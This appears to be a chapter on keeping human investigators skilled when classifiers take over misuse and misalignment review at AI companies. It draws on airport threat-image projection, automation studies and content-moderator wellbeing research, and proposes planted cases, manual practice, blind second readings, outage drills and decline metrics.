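Companies don't need to preserve every skill. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, one of the letters about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and can pay more attention to others, such as deciding which growths matter. The researchers argue this shift becomes unsafe only if institutions don't preserve the abilities people need when the automation is absent, degraded or misleading.

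The argument is strongest for hash matching. It recognises known abuse images far more accurately than a person could from memory, and offenders can't change which image an existing hash identifies. The company can check that the system works by running a test file through it. No one is harmed if investigators can't recognise thousands of known images, and the investigators are spared from looking at them.

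The argument is also reasonable for skills that people could quickly regain. For example, an investigator who has forgotten a policy's wording can reread it in ten minutes. The argument is less reasonable for skills like tracing a network of accounts by hand, because someone who has never done this can't learn it during an incident.

It is weaker where the classifier's advantage depends on offenders behaving as they did before. A classifier may detect every kind of misuse in its test set better than people do and still miss a new kind. Someone then has to recognise the first examples without an alert, as the outside investigators did with the propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, and a person who has spent three years confirming or dismissing alerts has had little practice at doing so.

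Keeping reviewers' skills sharp only partly prepares a company for a classifier outage. If the classifier in the running example stopped working, the company's 84 reviewers could read about 10,000 of the day's ten million conversations, or 0.1%, so even very skilled reviewers couldn't replace it. The company would need people who noticed that the alerts had stopped, knew which kinds of misuse were most dangerous and could decide which services to restrict until the classifier was back. Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers were off on its contractor platforms for eleven months, so a company can't assume that someone will notice an outage.

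The strongest reason to keep investigators skilled is that the company needs them to check whether the classifier is still better than they are. Suppose an audit sample of cases the classifier cleared contains 100 violations. Reviewers who recognise 80% of violations will report that the classifier missed 80. If their skill declines and they recognise only 50%, they will report 50. The classifier will appear to have cut its misses by more than a third, although it hasn't changed, and the company will seem to have good evidence for relying on people even less.

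## How to keep investigators capable

Airports have worked on a similar problem for decades. Screeners may go a whole career without seeing a real bomb, so airports plant fake ones to keep them in practice and check that they are still paying attention. AI companies could plant fake violations among the cases investigators review, but this mainly helps people notice familiar kinds of violation. Companies would need other ways to maintain other abilities, such as working without software or recognising a new method of misuse.

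### Planted cases with immediate feedback

Airports call their method threat image projection. Software adds a recorded X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was a projection. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the added image. A screener who misses a projection gets a message showing where it was. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), as it stood in January 2020, forbids any advance hint of a projection and requires airports' systems to store each screener's results for at least a year.

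The method is meant to counter the prevalence effect and the lack of feedback. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites earlier research in which detection rose at airports that adopted projection, compared with airports that did not. It also reports four experiments in which students searched for letters. Adding planted targets helped them find other rare targets, but only ones that resembled the planted ones. When every planted target was a T, for example, students got no better at finding an O.

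In the last experiment, detection of the letter planted most often rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. Plants made up a quarter of all trials, far more than at any airport, so a company shouldn't expect as large a gain. The gain was also mostly limited to the letter planted most often, so reviewers who get planted spam every day probably won't get better at noticing requests for help with a weapon. Most plants should therefore represent the most harmful violations, even if these are the least common.

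Plants also measure individual performance, but each person has to see many of them. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport. They calculated reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them rather than luck. On average, a screener had to see 125 projections for a reliability of 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for the screener.

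At this airport's rate of 2.9%, a reviewer with 120 alerts a shift would see three or four planted violations. These would take about 14 minutes to read and would raise the total share of violations in the queue from 1% to nearly 4%. The company would need about three months of shifts to reach a reliability of 0.8.

The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items, and screeners who were better at spotting projections were more likely to catch them. Screeners caught 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for projections. A company should therefore treat its reviewers' detection rate for planted violations as an optimistic estimate of the share of real violations they notice.

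Part of the gap could arise because staff learn to recognise the signs of a planted threat. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested this with 83 screeners and 600 projected images from an airport. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to everything around it. This raised the detection rate for those images by an estimated 6.5 percentage points, but the rate across all images by only about one point. Easy backgrounds had a much larger effect, as leaving out projections onto nearly empty bags and trays lowered the detection rate by about 10 points.

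Planted conversations could be easier to recognise than planted bombs. An invented user may have no account history, write like a language model or state a criminal purpose more plainly than real offenders do. The company can base plants on real past violations, changing the identifying details and adding a believable account history. It can then ask a few reviewers to pick out the plants from a mixed batch and, if they do better than chance, to explain how they recognised them. The company should also replace plants regularly. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, screeners detected a larger share of the projected images over four years, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the screeners had improved or had learned to recognise the images.

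The review software must reveal a plant before the reviewer's decision takes effect, or a fictional threat could end in a report to the police. But Buser and colleagues warn that with immediate feedback, screeners may assume a bag is safe once they learn that it contains no projection. A few plants should therefore come without immediate feedback. The airport's covert tests worked this way, and screeners discussed the outcome with staff afterwards.

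### Giving work back to people

Planted cases do little to maintain skills for tasks that software has taken over entirely. One remedy is to return such a task to people for a short time. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested this in a flight simulation much like the one in the 1993 complacency experiments. In the middle of the second of three half-hour sessions, some participants took over monitoring the engines from the software for ten minutes. Others did so only if they had been missing too many of the software's failures.

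Everyone detected few failures during the first 40 minutes with the software. After the ten minutes of manual work, both groups noticed significantly more failures than people whose engine task had stayed automated. The experiment is good evidence that a short spell of manual work makes people watch the software more closely afterwards. It doesn't show whether the benefit lasts for weeks, or whether manual work restores a lost skill. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* cites several studies as evidence that adjusting automation in this way can also maintain skills.

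At an AI company, the monitors would keep running and could still stop an agent. One morning every two weeks, investigators would get the raw records of several runs without the automated investigation. They would work out what the agent did, then compare their account with the automated one. Someone who had recently missed several planted cases could do this more often, like the participants who took over only when they were doing badly. If a manual investigation takes three hours and checking the automated one takes 30 minutes, each exercise takes two and a half extra hours.

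Investigators can regularly review a small number of the routine cases that software would normally settle, without seeing its score, summary or verdict. This is mainly meant to keep their skills from decaying and to keep them familiar with ordinary traffic. Asking investigators for a first judgement before they see the score helps with cases already in the queue, but they still don't see the cases that software has removed.

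No study in this field has tested how much unaided practice people need. The best evidence comes from the Boeing 747 pilots, who flew well by hand but struggled to navigate without a computer, a skill none of them practised. So practising the parts of the job that still feel familiar would be a poor use of time. Investigators should instead practise linking accounts by hand and forming their own explanations of what an agent did. Their practice cases need to include confirmed violations, because a random set of alerts would mainly give them practice in dismissing false alarms.

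### Rotation between kinds of work

Rotating investigators between tasks helps counter both inattention and narrow skills. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners changed position about every 20 minutes. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, describes a study in which screeners' detection began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. The first drop was 2%, but detection fell faster later in the shift. Reviewers of text set their own pace, so these times are a rough guide at most. A company could compare how many planted cases people detect in the first and fourth half-hours of a session and set session lengths accordingly.

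Rotating investigators over weeks between the alert queue, investigations and open search teaches them what violations look like before and after a classifier has sorted them. The benefits are probably modest. *More Hype Than Substance?* (Mlekus and Maier, 2021) combined 56 studies of job and task rotation across many occupations. Rotation had a correlation of 0.13 with individual performance, which accounts for less than 2% of the differences between people, and −0.13 with stress and burnout. It was more strongly related to workers' flexibility, at 0.32, which is useful to a team that must cover for absent colleagues.

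Rotating investigators too often would harm investigations, because someone who has spent three weeks on a network of accounts knows many details that no handover note contains. The company should rotate investigators when their cases close and reserve frequent rotation for the alert queue.

### Blind second readings

The company should have a second investigator judge a random sample of cases without knowing the first verdict. Comparing the two verdicts on each case shows how much the outcome depends on who reviews it.

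The simplest measure, the share of cases on which both readers agree, is misleading when violations are rare. Suppose two reviewers each read the same 1,000 alerts. Both clear 930, both report 20, and they disagree on 50. They agree on 95% of alerts, which sounds excellent. But each reported only 45 alerts, so they would have agreed on about 91.4% if they had picked those alerts at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

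kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

The two reviewers' agreement, corrected for chance, is (0.95 − 0.914) ÷ (1 − 0.914), or about 0.42, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Of the 70 alerts that at least one of them reported, both reported only 20.

The pattern of disagreement among reviewers suggests what to fix. If every pair of reviewers disagrees about the same kind of case, the policy is probably unclear. If one reviewer disagrees with everyone, that person may need training, or may be the only one who has noticed a new method of misuse. Someone has to read the disputed cases to find out which explanation is right.

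High agreement doesn't prove that the readers are right, because the same disguise can fool both. A second reading also may not reduce missed violations. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites one experiment in which having two searchers reduced the prevalence effect and another in which it didn't. A company that wants only to measure consistency can limit the extra work by rereading a small share of cases.

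### Solved cases and outage drills

New investigators can learn from archived cases what they would once have learned from routine work. They see the evidence as it stood on the first day of a closed case, decide what to check next, and give a verdict before learning the outcome. An experienced investigator then goes through the reasoning with them. If short cases take 15 minutes each, including the discussion, 200 of them take 50 hours. A new investigator could finish them in a few months, instead of the year or so it would take in the queue.

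Schwaninger and Wales report in *One year later* that airport screeners performed better after training with software that makes the images harder as each person improves. An AI company could order its archive of old cases by difficulty in the same way. The archive should include innocent cases and investigations that led nowhere, because apprentices who see only confirmed violations may learn to find guilt everywhere. Apprentices also need time on live leads, because old cases won't include methods that nobody has seen yet.

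Drills with the classifier switched off prepare investigators for a classifier failure. The company should run them on a copy of past traffic, so that users stay protected. In one version, the organisers quietly stop the alerts for one type of misuse and measure how long the team takes to notice. In another, the team knows the classifier has failed and must decide which services to restrict and what to read first.

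Nobody appears to have tested such drills with people who investigate AI misuse or misalignment. The company should vary the drills, since the pilots' results suggest that rehearsing a few familiar failures is not enough. A half-day drill for ten people every quarter takes 40 staff hours, an average of about three hours a week.

### Workload and disturbing material

A tired or distressed investigator may stop reading a violent conversation once there is enough evidence to close the case, and miss a detail that identifies a victim. Studies of moderators have mainly measured distress, so it is uncertain how much accuracy suffers. But when investigators leave because of the work, the team loses their skills.

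For *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, Spence and DeMarco (2025) surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company. About a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress, and a third had scores associated with clinical depression. Moderators who saw distressing content daily scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. The weekly or monthly group scored almost the same as those who saw it less often.

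If daily exposure causes the difference, a company should spread disturbing cases across the team so that nobody gets them every day. But that would expose people who now see very little, and a survey taken at one time can't establish the cause. People who are already distressed may also be more likely to find content distressing. Limiting each investigator to two days a week of such cases, with the right to decline certain material, seems a reasonable precaution.

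In the same survey, moderators who used support services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering, but their general distress was not clearly different from that of other moderators. Those who worried about confidentiality were considerably more distressed. *When Testing AI Tests Us*, which considers the mental health of people who test AI systems, describes an earlier study in which moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed. Investigators often handle secret cases, so the company needs to tell them which colleagues and counsellors they can talk to.

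Blurring images or removing their colour is easy, and Facebook offers both to its moderators. Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026) tested these measures in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, with 309 people in one study and 365 in another. Neither measure reduced anxiety, bad mood or intrusive memories, even when people chose the format themselves, though those who chose it believed it had helped. Few participants had ever been moderators, and each format applied to every image. In an earlier experiment that the paper describes, people who could adjust the blur on each image ended in a better mood than those who saw unblurred images, so that kind of control may be worth offering. These measures change only images, so they do little for investigators who read violent text all day.

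Training may help people cope. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) followed 311 moderators at TaskUs, an outsourcing company, during a resilience programme held in paid working time. Over about their first 16 months, secondary traumatic stress did not rise significantly, though burnout got slightly worse. The study had no comparison group, only 131 people completed the last survey, and the researchers work for TaskUs. The programme may have helped, but the results could also reflect unhappy moderators leaving before the end.

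Reducing investigators' hours of exposure protects them more dependably than any of these measures. A company that plans for eight hours of cases a day leaves its investigators no time to recover from a bad case or talk to anyone about it.

### A week for a team of ten

Suppose a misuse team has ten investigators, each with 30 hours a week for cases and practice. Breaks, meetings, support and writing up take the rest of their time. In the plan below, the team spends a fifth of its 300 hours looking outside the queue, as suggested earlier for misuse review, and a tenth on training. These shares are a judgement, and the figures are invented.

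| Work | Hours | Share | What the hours provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated cases | 210 | 70% | 210 cases at an average of one hour each |
| Samples of cleared cases | 15 | 5% | 225 short conversations, most from just below the alert threshold |
| Planted cases | 9 | 3% | 30 short plants, at 12 minutes to prepare and six to read |
| Open search | 36 | 12% | Most of one 40-hour lead |
| Training | 30 | 10% | Unaided cases (10 hours), second readings (8), solved cases (9) and drills (3) |

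Investigators take turns doing most of the open search, one person at a time for about two weeks, so each does roughly five weeks of it a year. The day's manual investigations can replace some of the unaided cases.

Suppose 300 escalated cases arrive each week. The 210 most important contain 28 real violations, and the other 90 contain two. Investigators recognise 80% of the violations they read. Under the plan, they read the 210 cases and find about 22 violations a week, while software settles the other 90. If the team spent all 300 hours on escalated cases, it would find 24.

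The team would find about 83 more violations a year, fewer than two a week, but would give up about 47 leads. If one lead in 20 uncovers an operation with 20 violations, as in the earlier example, those leads would reveal two or three operations, with a total of about 47 violations that the classifier had missed. Working the queue would still find more violations. But the team would no longer learn about new methods, have any estimate of what the classifier misses, or know how well its own members are doing.

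The count also assumes that investigators' skills don't decline without practice. If the share of violations they recognize fell from 80% to 75%, they would find 22.5 violations in 300 hours, about as many as they now find in 210 hours. No study shows whether three hours of training a week prevents a decline that large, so the company would have to track its own team's results.

Severe cases should never wait for the sake of the plan. When too many arrive, the team should take hours from open search first and keep the planted cases, because people are most likely to start missing things in a busy week. If this happens most weeks, the team is too small. A misalignment team might spend 100 hours on samples, planted cases and open search, and 170 on escalated cases, because shared errors are a greater danger in misalignment review.

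### Early signs of decline

Four measures can reveal a decline before it causes a serious failure, though each can also change for other reasons.

| Measure | Warning sign | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided accuracy on a fixed test set | Falls from one quarter to the next | Policy has changed since the company set the answers |
| Detection of planted cases | Falls, especially for severe violations | New plants are harder |
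| Reversals on second reading | Rise within one kind of case | Policy is unclear, or offenders have changed methods |
| Time per case | Falls sharply for cleared cases | Better tools, or an easier mix |

For the fixed test, each investigator could judge five short cases a week from a set of 260, seeing each case once a year. They shouldn't learn the answers, or next year's test would measure their memory of them. Three months of results estimate a person's accuracy to within about ten percentage points, so the test can show a large decline in one person or a smaller one across the team. The company also needs a changing set of recent cases to detect when investigators' knowledge is outdated.

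With 30 planted cases a week, the company can estimate the team's detection rate each month to within about seven percentage points. Each investigator gets only 13 of those cases a month, so the margin for one person is more than 20 points. Even a full year provides only about 150 cases per person, fewer than the 214 needed to assess airport screeners with a reliability of 0.8. The company can use individual results to decide who gets extra practice, but they are too imprecise to decide who gets a bonus or a warning.

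Time per case is the quickest measure to collect. In the first of the letter-search experiments, people who saw no planted targets took about 2.8 seconds to decide that a target was absent, while those given planted targets or a similar block of practice trials took 3.0 seconds. The faster group also missed more targets. An investigator who starts clearing cases much faster may have stopped looking properly. Comparing times on the same test cases can rule out an easier queue as the cause.

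The number of cases an investigator closes and how often they agree with the classifier are not good measures of skill, though many managers will already have both figures. The quickest way to close cases is to clear them unread, and when 99% of alerts are false, someone who does this will seldom be wrong.

Rating reviewers by how often they agree with the classifier rewards them for copying it. Suppose the classifier is right on 90% of a set of cases. A reviewer who always accepts its verdict agrees with it 100% of the time and is right 90% of the time. A reviewer who corrects half of its mistakes and adds none is right 95% of the time, but would be rated lower because they agree with the classifier only 95% of the time.
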